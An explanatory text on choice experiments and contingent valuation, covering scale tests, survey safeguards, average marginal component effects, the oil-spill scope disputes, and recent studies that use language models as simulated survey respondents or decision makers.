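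Joffre Swait and Louviere (1993) gave a test for such comparisons in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*. The test uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed choices, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. Suppose a fuller version of the dental survey collected 1,000 choices from each town.

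1. Fit each town separately. If the log-likelihoods are −613 and −673, they sum to −1,286.
2. Fit both towns with one set of part-worths, but multiply all of them by a single factor for the second town. Suppose the best factor is 0.5 and the log-likelihood is −1,287.1.
3. Double the difference between these two figures, which gives 2.2. The separate fits used six coefficients, while the joint fit used three plus the factor, so the joint fit has two fewer. Chance alone would exceed 6.0 only 5 per cent of the time, so the towns could have the same relative tastes.
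4. Fit both towns again with the factor fixed at 1. If the log-likelihood falls to −1,297.1, twice the drop is 20, far above the 3.8 that chance would exceed 5 per cent of the time. The towns therefore differ in scale.

If the joint fit in step 3 had been much worse than the separate ones, the towns would have different relative tastes, and the test would stop there. A less formal check is to plot one town's part-worths against the other's. If only scale differs, the points should lie close to a straight line through the origin.

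The test can show that two groups' part-worths are proportional, but not why, so it can't fix the problem with Thurstone's proposal to measure tolerance by the range of a group's scale values. Two groups whose values have the same proportions but different ranges would pass step 3 and fail step 4, whether the group with the narrower range was more tolerant or just underlined names carelessly.

Including a price, or another attribute that both groups value equally, would help distinguish these explanations. If students chose between rooms with different neighbours and rents, a more tolerant second group would give up less money than the first to avoid a particular neighbour. A second group that was only more careless would give up the same amount as the first, because carelessness shrinks the coefficients for rent and neighbours in the same proportion.

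Individuals within a group can also differ in scale. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, compared models on ten data sets and found that those that allowed for these differences fitted better than the usual mixed logit. But Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning from Stephane Hess and John Rose that even a model in which both scale and taste vary may not be able to separate the two. A model's "scale" parameter therefore may not measure noise.

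A harder questionnaire can affect estimates in the same way as a group of respondents whose choices are noisier. Johnston and colleagues report that some studies found no change in estimated values when tasks became more complex, as expected if complexity only added noise. Other studies found that coefficients changed by different proportions, which changes willingness to pay.

### Safeguards and the errors they catch

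Survey researchers have developed precautions, partly through guidance from professional bodies. ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research, published a checklist by Bridges, Hauber and colleagues in *Conjoint Analysis Applications in Health* (2011). The checklist has ten items, each with a main question and three further ones, and does not endorse any particular method of conjoint analysis. The ISPOR report *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016) adds questions for researchers to consider when justifying and interpreting their analysis. Johnston and colleagues give similar advice for environmental and health surveys, with more detail on developing the questionnaire.

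Varying attributes independently, at random or in a balanced design, prevents the researcher from crediting one attribute with the effect of another. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe an experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together in a news story. Its results couldn't show which of the three had influenced readers, or whether readers had inferred something else, such as the immigrant's education.

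Rotating the order protects against habits like the preference for the first appointment. The order of the attributes also matters, because a respondent may read only the top few lines. In their experiment on presidential candidates, Hainmueller and colleagues randomised that order for each respondent but then kept it fixed, so that respondents could find the same information in the same place each time. Johnston and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the tasks too, because early answers can influence later ones and respondents learn or tire as they go. Randomising spreads these effects over all the tasks, as Gorsuch's reversed questionnaires did for tiredness.

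An opt-out, such as "neither appointment", shows whether patients prefer an appointment to none at all. Without it, a patient who would rather skip the check-up still has to pick an appointment, and the practice will overestimate demand. Comparing appointments with none also gives the preference scale a zero point, which choices between two appointments can't provide.

An opt-out differs from a "no answer" box, which Johnston and colleagues think isn't always necessary. People may tick that box because they are indifferent, need more time, don't understand the question or want to avoid the effort of deciding.

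Many surveys include a task with a dominated option to find respondents who aren't paying attention. The dental practice might offer an appointment in one week with the usual dentist for £40 against one in three weeks with a new dentist for £60. Someone who clicks at random will fail this check half the time. But the better appointment's utility is only 2.22 higher in the fitted model, which therefore predicts that 10 per cent of choices will go to the worse one. Some of those patients may want a new dentist, and others will have made a single slip. If the researcher removes everyone who fails, the remaining data will make patients' choices look less noisy than they are. The check also misses anyone who looks only at the price, since the better appointment is also the cheaper one.

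Repeating a task shows how much of the noise comes from individual respondents answering inconsistently. In task 3, 57 per cent of patients chose A. If each answer were an independent random draw with that probability, only 51 per cent of patients would give the same answer twice, whereas nearly all would if the split came from stable differences between patients.

Researchers can hold some tasks back to test whether the part-worths predict choices that weren't used to estimate them. For task 4, the difference in utility is 0.77 − 0.48 = 0.29, which gives a share of 57 per cent. If patients habitually favoured the first appointment as described earlier, the share would be 62 per cent. A large enough survey could detect the difference, although an interaction between the wait and the dentist might also produce it. Holdout tasks extend Thurstone's idea of erasing shares and reconstructing them,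 but respondents are still answering hypothetical questions.

Pilots and interviews can reveal misunderstandings that no statistical check would find. If patients take "new dentist" to mean a recently qualified one, their answers may still be consistent, pass the attention check and predict the holdout task well, but the part-worth would measure their distrust of inexperienced dentists. Johnston and colleagues suggest at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more if the subject is unfamiliar. People in a group influence each other, so one-to-one interviews are better for sensitive topics and for finding out how a person interprets each question. A small pilot can then test whether the prices are in a useful range. Johnston and colleagues advise recruiting for all these stages from the population that the survey is about, because students in a class may misread the questions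 differently from other people.

Standard errors also have to account for each person giving several answers. Suppose 300 patients each complete eight tasks, and they choose the cheaper appointment in about half of the 2,400 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that share would be 1.0 percentage point. But a patient who is short of money will tend to choose the cheaper appointment every time. If the correlation between answers from the same patient is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as large, and the standard error is 1.8 points. If every patient always answered the same way, there would in effect be only 300 answers, and the standard error would be 2.9 points.

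Hainmueller and colleagues recommend clustering standard errors by respondent, which allows any pattern of correlation within one person's answers as long as there are many respondents. Another method is to repeatedly resample whole respondents with replacement and recalculate the result each time. The basic Swait–Louviere test exaggerates the evidence for a difference between groups because its log-likelihood treats all answers as independent, even those from the same person.

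### Average effects without a utility model

All these estimates of part-worths rely on the logit model. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes from one level to another. For a candidate's income, a researcher would find the probability that voters choose a rich candidate over an opponent, then subtract the probability that they choose a poor but otherwise identical candidate over the same opponent. The researcher would repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and average the results.

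No survey could ask all of those questions. The candidate experiment had eight attributes and 186,624 possible profiles, but its 311 respondents compared only 1,733 pairs. If the computer draws every attribute independently at random, however, rich and poor candidates have the same mix of other attributes on average. The AMCE is then the share of rich candidates chosen minus the share of poor candidates chosen. This holds whether respondents add up utilities or follow a rule of thumb, such as ruling out anyone over 70.

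The measure assumes that earlier tasks and the order of the two profiles don't affect the choice. Hainmueller and colleagues tested the first assumption in a second experiment, where Americans chose between immigrants applying for admission. In each of the five tasks, needing an interpreter lowered an immigrant's probability of being chosen by 13 to 19 percentage points compared with speaking fluent English. The differences between tasks were small enough to be due to chance.

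An average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the mix of other attributes in the experiment. Being a doctor instead of a janitor raised an immigrant's chance of admission by 22 percentage points if the immigrant had no plans to look for work, but by only 7 points if they had a contract with an employer, and the smaller effect was not statistically significant. If profiles were split evenly between these two situations, the average effect would be 14.5 points. If nine in ten had a contract, it would be 8.5 points. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest weighting all combinations equally unless there is a good reason to do otherwise, and always reporting the weights.

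Estimates that don't rely on a utility model have the error-scale problem too. If half the respondents click at random, every AMCE is half what it would have been, and comparisons with a more attentive group will be misleading.

Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik (2022) raised a different objection in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* An AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so it can have the opposite sign to what most people prefer. Suppose candidates vary only in gender and tax policy. Sixty per cent of voters choose by tax policy, and prefer a woman if the candidates agree on it. The other 40 per cent always choose a man over a woman, and consider tax policy only if both candidates are the same gender. With random profiles, being a woman raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points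 among the first group and lowers it by 50 among the second. The AMCE is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50, or −5 points, although 60 per cent of voters prefer a woman to an otherwise identical man.

In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) defended the AMCE as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences because it describes an effect on vote shares. In the example, a party that replaced a male candidate with a female one would lose 5 percentage points of the vote on average across these contests. The party could use this figure to forecast its vote, but a newspaper would be wrong to report it as "most voters prefer men".

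## Contingent valuation and the tests of scope, 1989 to 2017

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks what people would pay for a good that has no market. It became evidence in a legal dispute after March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Lawyers could use market prices to estimate the losses of fishing crews and hotels, but not how much people who never went to Alaska cared about its birds and coastline. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) call the value people place on nature they never use "passive-use value" in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*.

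Later in 1989 a federal appeals court ruled in Ohio v. Department of the Interior that public authorities could recover lost passive-use value from polluters if they could measure it reliably. The court did not define "reliably", so the validity of survey answers became a legal question.

*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports a national household survey that Alaska paid for after the Exxon Valdez spill. The survey asked people whether they would vote for a programme to prevent a similar spill if it cost their household a stated amount in tax. The median household would pay about $31, which comes to nearly $3 billion across the country. According to Carson (2012), Alaska shared the results with Exxon, which settled for about that sum. A team that included McFadden put the direct economic losses at $4 million.

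### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon also hired economists. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people would offer more money to save more birds. Desvousges had expected contingent valuation to pass this test easily.

The questionnaire described ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, where migrating birds land and die. A new regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Respondents wrote down the most their household would pay each year. The team recruited 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area, far from the birds' migration route, so that their answers would mostly reflect passive-use value. Each shopper saw one of three versions, which differed only in the number of bird deaths the netting would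 prevent.

| Deaths prevented per year | Described as a share of the birds on the route | Answers analysed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The $8 difference between the means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds has a standard error of about $15, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from −$21 to $37. The data are consistent with some increase, but not with anything close to a doubling. It is surprising that people would pay $80 for the first 2,000 birds and almost nothing for the next 198,000, even though nobody would expect a household to pay a hundred times as much, or $8,000 a year, for all of them.

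Scope insensitivity is a weak or absent response to quantity. A scope test checks for it by varying the quantity, and researchers have since run such tests on language models. In a second experiment, with 1,607 shoppers, Desvousges and colleagues compared a programme for small oil spills with one that covered both small and large spills. People offered no more for the larger programme.

Defenders of contingent valuation criticised the bird questionnaire. Arrow and colleagues accepted that shoppers might have treated "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" as essentially the same. That could explain why the answers were equal, but not why they were as high as $80. The survey team also discarded 29 per cent of the answers, including refusals to name a sum and zeros that seemed to be protests. The shoppers were not a representative sample, but this matters less for a comparison between randomly assigned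 groups than for an estimate of national damages.

### Embedding and the purchase of moral satisfaction

*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) varied whether people valued a good alone or as part of a larger one. In telephone interviews around Vancouver, one group was asked what they would pay for better environmental services, which included preparing for disasters. They were then asked how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of the disaster share should go to rescue equipment and trained staff. On average, they offered about $136 for the whole package and allotted about $14 to rescue equipment and staff. Another group, asked only about rescue equipment and staff, offered about $123.

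This is the embedding effect, in which people value a good very differently alone than as part of a larger package. The term covers two results here. The value of the rescue equipment fell from $123 to $14 when people considered the whole package first, and separate groups offered nearly the same amount for the package as for one small part of it. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review of scope tests, Carson preferred the word "scope" because writers had used "embedding" for several patterns, only some of which violate economic theory. Someone who has already paid for many environmental improvements has less money left and may see less need for another, so the fall in value can be rational. It is much harder to defend valuing the whole package at nearly the same amount as one small part.

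Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction, the feeling of having contributed to a good cause. Saving 2,000 birds may feel as worthy as saving 200,000. If so, the amount people say they would pay reflects how much they approve of the cause, and multiplying it by the number of households doesn't give the value of the birds. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) gave people one-sentence descriptions of problems and remedies. Some people stated how much they would contribute, while others rated the remedies or the satisfaction of contributing to them. The rankings were similar, as we would expect if people were using the sums to express an attitude.

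However, a correlation between satisfaction and payment doesn't show that people pay for the satisfaction, because they might enjoy contributing most to the causes they value most. In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) reported 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit this account. They favoured the explanation that people answer according to a prominent feature, such as the kind of good, and give too little weight to quantity. Bishop (2018) pointed out that embedding also occurs with private goods, which people don't buy to feel virtuous, and in experiments with real transactions. The effect therefore isn't limited to good causes or hypothetical questions, but it is still a problem for estimating damages.

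### The adding-up test

Economic theory doesn't specify how much more people should pay for a larger good, so a scope test can't show whether a difference is the right size. In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), Diamond and Hausman argued for a stricter check, the adding-up test.

Suppose a lake has two polluted bays, and one group of households would pay an average of $30 to clean the north bay. A second group, told that the north bay will be cleaned anyway at a cost to them of $30, would pay an average of $10 more to clean the south bay. A third group, asked about cleaning both bays, should then be willing to pay an average of $40.

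Diminishing value can't explain a failure of the test. The south bay might also be worth $30 alone but only $10 once the north bay is clean. The test already allows for this drop because it adds the value the south bay has after the north bay has been cleaned.

Suppose the answers are $30 for the north bay, $28 for the south bay once the north is clean, and $33 for both. A large enough survey would pass a scope test, because $33 is more than $30, but it would fail the adding-up test badly, because the two parts add up to $58, not $33.

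Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. Twenty-one years later, Desvousges, Mathews and Train applied the test to a package of improvements to rivers and lakes, and reported that the values of the parts added up to far more than the value of the whole. John Whitehead objected that their data were poor and that the result was sensitive to how they estimated willingness to pay. Whitehead (2024) continued the exchange, defending his methods as mostly standard practice. The test is difficult partly because respondents have to believe that part of the package is already certain. If they doubt this, they may include that part's value in their answer, which makes the sum too large.

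### What the NOAA panel recommended

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for assessing oil-spill damage, asked a panel of six experts whether contingent valuation was reliable enough. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, led it. Desvousges, Diamond, Hausman, Kahneman and McFadden all testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. The panel's report in 1993 set out guidelines for such surveys, including these:

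| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ask for a vote on a programme at a stated cost | People rarely have to price public goods, and overstating a sum costs them nothing |
| Remind people of undamaged substitutes | They may value one beach as if there were no others |
| Remind people that paying leaves less for other things | They may answer without considering their budget |
| Offer a "no answer" option and ask why people chose it | Some people are indifferent, undecided or bored |
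| Ask "Why did you vote yes/no?" | The vote may express anger at oil companies |
| Show that answers respond to scope | People may ignore the size of the damage |

The yes-or-no vote is again a forced choice, this time between the programme and the money. It shows only whether a household values the programme at more than the stated cost, so researchers quote different costs to different groups. If 60 per cent vote yes at $10 and 40 per cent at $50, the median household values the programme at between $10 and $50.

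Arrow and colleagues thought a yes-or-no vote would be more realistic than an open question and would give people no strategic reason to lie. But votes can also produce implausible values. In the oil-spill experiment, 34 per cent of shoppers agreed to pay $1,000 a year when the questionnaire proposed that sum, while only 3 per cent of those asked to name a sum wrote $1,000 or more. Answers were no more sensitive to scope with yes-or-no questions than with open ones.

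The budget reminder addresses a problem with any survey about a single good. A household might sincerely offer $50 to prevent one oil spill, but paying $50 to prevent every possible spill and other environmental problem could take much of its income, or even exceed it. Arrow and colleagues thought that even the best surveys had not yet dealt with this problem convincingly.

The "no answer" option departs from Thurstone's practice of making everyone choose. Carson and colleagues later repeated the Alaska survey with an option not to vote. When they counted people who chose not to vote as voting against the programme, the estimated value hardly changed.

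For the scope test, the panel rejected the easier method of asking the same person about several sizes of spill. A respondent who sees 2,000 and 200,000 birds side by side will realise that the larger number should get a higher value, and may adjust the answer just to look consistent. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the bird study, defended side-by-side questions in a foreword to its 2010 edition. He argued that shoppers see the alternatives when they buy things, so a test with separate groups is more demanding than a market. Both points are sound, but only separate groups can show whether quantity affects people who have nothing to compare it with. Discrete choice experiments usually show each respondent several levels, so their estimates of willingness to pay may look sensitive to scope partly because respondents can compare quantities.

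Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey following the guidelines could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". They noted that market researchers find surveys better at predicting relative demand than absolute demand. They suggested that the government value a few standard oil spills carefully, so that respondents to later surveys could judge whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing a standard one.

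### How much response is enough

Under the panel's guidelines, a survey was unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness" to the scope of the damage. When NOAA proposed to require only a statistically detectable difference, Arrow, Solow and two other panel members objected. They said in 1994 that "plausibly" would have been a better word than "adequately", and that deciding what was plausible required judgement.

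The bird study shows why detecting a statistically significant difference isn't enough. Mean willingness to pay rose by only $8, or 10 per cent, when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, and the difference wasn't significant. If about 8,000 people had answered each version, the same $8 difference would usually have been significant, and the survey would have passed the scope test even though the answers were no more sensitive to the number of birds.

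Carson counted more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger good. *Contingent Valuation* (2000), which he wrote with two colleagues, concludes that careful design can resolve many of the alleged problems with the method. Desvousges, Mathews and Train made their own list in 2012 and found a significant number of failures and many mixed results. Carson's count refutes the claim that survey answers never respond to scope, but most of the studies only tested for a difference, so it doesn't show that the answers change by a plausible amount.

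A weak response to scope can also be reasonable. If people care mainly about the survival of a species, 200,000 deaths among millions of birds may matter little more to them than 2,000. But someone who thinks this way should offer little in either case, so this defence is more convincing when respondents also put a low value on the smallest programme. Researchers can test it by asking people what they were paying for, or by including a version in which the species would die out.

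### Hypothetical bias and consequences

A survey could pass every test of scope and still overstate what people would pay. Hypothetical bias is the tendency to state a higher value in a hypothetical question than when real money is at stake. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared hypothetical and actual values, and found a median overstatement of 35 per cent.

Arrow and colleagues describe an early comparison by John Duffield and David Patterson. One group was asked what it would give to a conservation charity to support water flow in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and another was asked to actually give. More people agreed to contribute when the question was hypothetical, but the average contribution among those who agreed was about the same. Most of the bias was therefore in whether people would pay at all, and it would not have shown up in the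 size of the contributions alone.

Researchers have tried several remedies. Some warn respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay, a technique called cheap talk. Others ask those who say yes how certain they are and count only the confident ones. The size of the bias varies too much between studies for researchers to safely correct every answer by the typical 35 per cent.

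Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (2007) that survey questions should be classified by whether they are consequential, rather than whether they are hypothetical. A question is consequential if respondents believe that their answers might influence an outcome they care about. Economic theory predicts how people will answer consequential questions but makes no prediction about inconsequential ones.

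Suppose a programme is worth v dollars to a voter and would cost the voter D dollars in tax. If p is the chance that this vote decides the result, the expected gain from voting yes instead of no is p(v − D). For any p above zero, the voter does best to vote yes when v is greater than D and no when v is less than D. If p is zero, the vote cannot affect the result, so the voter loses nothing by answering to please the interviewer.

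This argument requires a single yes-or-no vote and a payment that nobody can avoid if the programme goes ahead. A question about voluntary donations doesn't meet the second requirement, because someone who wants the charity to start collecting has a reason to say yes and then let others pay. On this account, people in the Montana survey may have overstated their contributions because they thought their answers could have consequences. A typical conjoint task doesn't guarantee honest answers either, because with three or more options a voter may do better to support a second choice that has a chance of winning.

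Carson, Groves and John List published an experiment in 2014 in which people voted much the same way whether the chance that their vote would be binding was small or large, but voted yes more often when the chance was zero. This supports the theory for a simple purchase. In a national survey, researchers can only ask respondents whether they believe the government will take notice of the results.

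### The exchange of 2012 and the Deepwater Horizon

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and caused a much larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* returned to the dispute. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman argued that three old problems remained: hypothetical bias made answers too high, answers responded too weakly to scope, and people demanded far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He thought courts and governments should rely on experts instead.

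Carson replied that without surveys, decision makers tend to treat passive-use value as either zero or unlimited, and that contingent valuation offers a practical alternative to both. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012) reviewed the evidence in *From Exxon to BP* and took a position between Hausman's and Carson's, though closer to Carson's. They judged that a carefully constructed number was now more likely to be useful than no number. Under Hausman's alternative, experts who put a price on passive use would still need some evidence of what the public values, and people's purchases don't provide it.

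The government's economists had meanwhile begun a survey on the Gulf spill. Richard Bishop, Boyle, Carson and colleagues published the results in 2017 as *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*. A national sample of households voted on whether to pay a stated one-time tax for a programme to prevent a similar spill. One version of the survey described oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Another added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and young sea turtles. The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and $153 for the longer one. The second figure comes to $17.2 billion nationwide. BP had already settled with the government, so no court had to decide whether to accept the estimate.

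The $17 difference was statistically significant, so the survey passed its scope test, unlike the bird study. It also followed most of the NOAA panel's advice. But the longer list added several kinds of wildlife and raised the value by only an eighth. That increase might be right if households cared mainly about preventing another big spill, but far too small if they cared about each kind of harm. Another group could have voted on a programme that prevented only the additional injuries, with the others already prevented. If those households had been willing to pay much more than $17, the answers would have failed the adding-up test despite passing the scope test.

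## Language models as respondents in choice experiments, from 2022

Since 2022, researchers have given language models conjoint tasks and similar questions for two purposes. Some want to predict how people would answer, so that they can run a survey without recruiting respondents. Others want to know what the model itself tends to choose, because it may be used to book hotels or help run a hospital. The prompts and fitted equations can be identical, but a difference between the model's choices and people's choices counts as an error only for the first purpose.

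Suppose patients would pay £16 for a shorter wait, as in the dental survey, and a model's choices imply £40. If the model is standing in for the patients, its figure is £24 too high. If the researcher is studying the model's own tendencies, £40 is a valid result unless it comes from something other than the wait and the price, such as a habit of picking the first appointment listed, or fails to predict the model's other choices.

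### Standing in for people

In an influential early study from 2022, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, and its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the participants' own. In 2023 James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe collected hundreds of answers to each of their prompts from GPT-3.5 and used them to estimate willingness to pay for products and features. The estimates matched a human survey. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and both models were less patient than people. Asking the models to explain their choices narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

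Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) made a much more detailed comparison in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*. They repeated six published conjoint studies, comprising 13 experiments, on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models simulated the respondents. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of one real participant and saw the same profiles as that participant.

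| What should match | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appears among the chosen profiles | Correlation clearly above 0.7 | Every model passed in all 13 experiments |
| The mix of complete profiles chosen | No significant difference from the human choices | Every model failed in three of the six studies |
| The direction of average effects (AMCEs) | Same sign for over 70% of levels | Models usually passed or came close |
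| The size of average effects | Typical error below 5 percentage points | Models frequently failed |
| Each participant's own choices | Agreement score above 0.7 | No model passed |

The test that every model passed is very easy. Suppose candidates vary in sex, which has two levels, and occupation, which has ten. Men make up 55 per cent of the candidates people choose, and each occupation makes up either 8 or 12 per cent. Random choices would give 50 per cent for each sex and 10 per cent for each occupation. These shares would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones, because the correlation mostly reflects how many levels each attribute has.

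In the study of climate agreements, the models got the direction of most effects right but were far off on their size. The error-scale problem could explain part of the gap in size if the models answered with less noise than people. Fitting a common scale factor, as in Swait and Louviere's test, would show how much of the gap is due to scale.

Results also depended on which model Hung and colleagues used. In every study, many estimates differed between models by more than sampling error, while the sampling temperature mattered much less. No model was best throughout. The team avoided models that reason at length before answering, partly because of the cost, so newer models might do better.

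A more modest proposal is to survey fewer people instead of none. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) suggests recruiting perhaps 10 per cent of the usual sample and simulating the rest with a tuned model. The human answers are still needed to correct the simulated ones. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, 2024) warns that substituting simulated answers for human ones can make the bias worse, and proposes a statistical method for combining the two kinds of answer.

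### Why many answers are not many people

Suppose 60 of 100 patients always choose the cheaper appointment and the other 40 always choose their usual dentist. A model that picks the cheaper appointment with a probability of 0.6 will also do so about 60 times in 100 runs. But each patient makes the same choice in every question, while separate runs of the model have no such link between their answers. A researcher therefore won't find groups with different tastes among the runs, and running the model 10,000 times will only give a more precise estimate of the 0.6 probability.

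Personas, which are descriptions of a respondent included in the prompt, create some links between answers. But people who share an age, income and party still disagree, and models tend to give the most common answer for each description. If 60 per cent of young renters and 70 per cent of older homeowners would choose the cheaper appointment, a model that gives each group's typical answer will choose it every time for both. Hung and colleagues think this loss of variation helps explain their results, since a model can get the popularity of each attribute roughly right without reproducing how individuals trade one attribute against another.

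More detailed personas may help. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) proposes simulating each customer from the product reviews they have written. This adds information about individuals, but only those who write reviews.

### A hospital planning study

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied models' own choices by having them act as travel assistants. The models' implied willingness to pay was generally higher than estimates for humans in the economics literature. The researchers used the human estimates as context, not as correct answers. Changing the prompt shifted the estimates for models, so each one describes a model with a particular prompt.

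In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) checked whether such values reflect the options at all. Their example was an emergency department that can send people with minor problems to a separate unit. Opening the unit for longer shortens waits but uses more resources. An earlier simulation had produced 11 plans, with average waits of 85 to 100 minutes and opening hours of 21 to 84 a week. In any pair of these plans, the one with the shorter wait has the longer opening hours.

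The team used two versions of the model Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Each version answered as a patient, a physician and an operations manager. For each combination of version and role, the team fitted

log-odds of choosing the plan with the shorter wait = aW − bH + gz

W is that plan's advantage in waiting time and H is its extra opening hours, each rescaled so that its full range is 1. The term z is 1 if the plan comes first in the prompt and −1 if it comes second, so g measures the effect of order. The weight on waiting is a/(a + b). A weight of 0.64 means that cutting the average wait by one minute is worth about as much as adding seven and a half opening hours a week.

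The team estimated the coefficients from 24 pairs of plans, each shown in both orders, and held back the other 31 pairs to test the predictions. Their benchmark predicted choices from order alone, giving the first option the same probability in every pair. They compared Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, counted as 0 or 1. In each of five extra pairs, one option was better on both outcomes.

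| Version and role | Weight on waiting (95% interval) | Improvement in Brier score over order alone (95% interval) | Same plan chosen in both orders | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 0.70 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.006 (−0.003 to 0.018) | 26% | 7 of 10 |
| 9B, physician | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.006) | 19% | 9 of 10 |
| 9B, operations | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.011 to 0.017) | 23% | 8 of 10 |
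| 27B, patient | 0.75 (0.71 to 1.00) | 0.075 (0.032 to 0.119) | 35% | 10 of 10 |
| 27B, physician | 0.72 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.009 (−0.030 to 0.048) | 29% | 10 of 10 |
| 27B, operations | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) | 0.071 (0.033 to 0.109) | 61% | 10 of 10 |

For the 9B version, the fitted equation predicted between 85 and 90 per cent of the held-back choices, depending on the role. The benchmark, which used only the order of the options, did exactly as well, because both predicted the first option every time. All six times this version chose an option that was worse on both outcomes, that option was listed first. A researcher who always listed the plan with the shorter wait first would have concluded that waiting time strongly influenced the model's choices.

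The outcomes improved the predictions for the 27B version in the patient and operations roles, but it still chose the first option in 82 per cent of held-back tasks as a patient and 69 per cent as an operations manager. A respondent unaffected by order would average 50 per cent. As a physician, it also chose the first option 82 per cent of the time. The outcomes gave no clear improvement in that role, although it always picked the better option in the five extra pairs. The intervals for the three 27B weights overlap, so the study doesn't show that the roles led to different trade-offs.

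When the team repeated a question with the options in the same order, the answers matched between 75 and 90 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of a stable preference, because a habit of choosing the first option would also produce matching answers. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each plan didn't consistently predict the answers better than the two outcomes did.

The team then used the weights to select a plan. In five of the six cases, planning for the worst weight in the interval led to a different plan than using the average weight. For the 27B patient, planning for the worst weight cut the opening hours from 74 to 56 a week and added about a minute to the average wait.

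In a separate experiment on clinic appointments, the team asked a smaller version of Qwen3.5 to simulate staff in different roles and rate the importance of waiting, idle time and overtime. In all 12 comparisons, each role initially gave its own concern more relative weight than the other roles did. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this held clearly in only three comparisons, and in only one if the simulated staff also exchanged arguments.

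Boresta and colleagues don't claim that any of these weights match those of real patients or staff. A hospital that used them instead of asking people would need to compare them with human weights as well as run these internal checks. Both model versions in the planning study were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

### The Moral Machine

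The Moral Machine is an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, with 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. For example, it can drive on and kill three people who are crossing against a red light, or swerve and kill its three passengers. This is a conjoint design in which the profiles are groups of potential victims. It varies nine attributes:

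- the victims' species, age, sex, fitness and social status
- how many there are
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians
- whether they are crossing legally
- whether the car swerves or stays on course

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, put text versions of these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models, like most people, favoured saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people on several attributes, and Takemoto suggested that models may be more uncompromising. But this comparison is between one model and the average of many people. If 60 per cent of people always save a woman over a man and 40 per cent always do the opposite, the average effect is only 20 percentage points, even though every individual is uncompromising.

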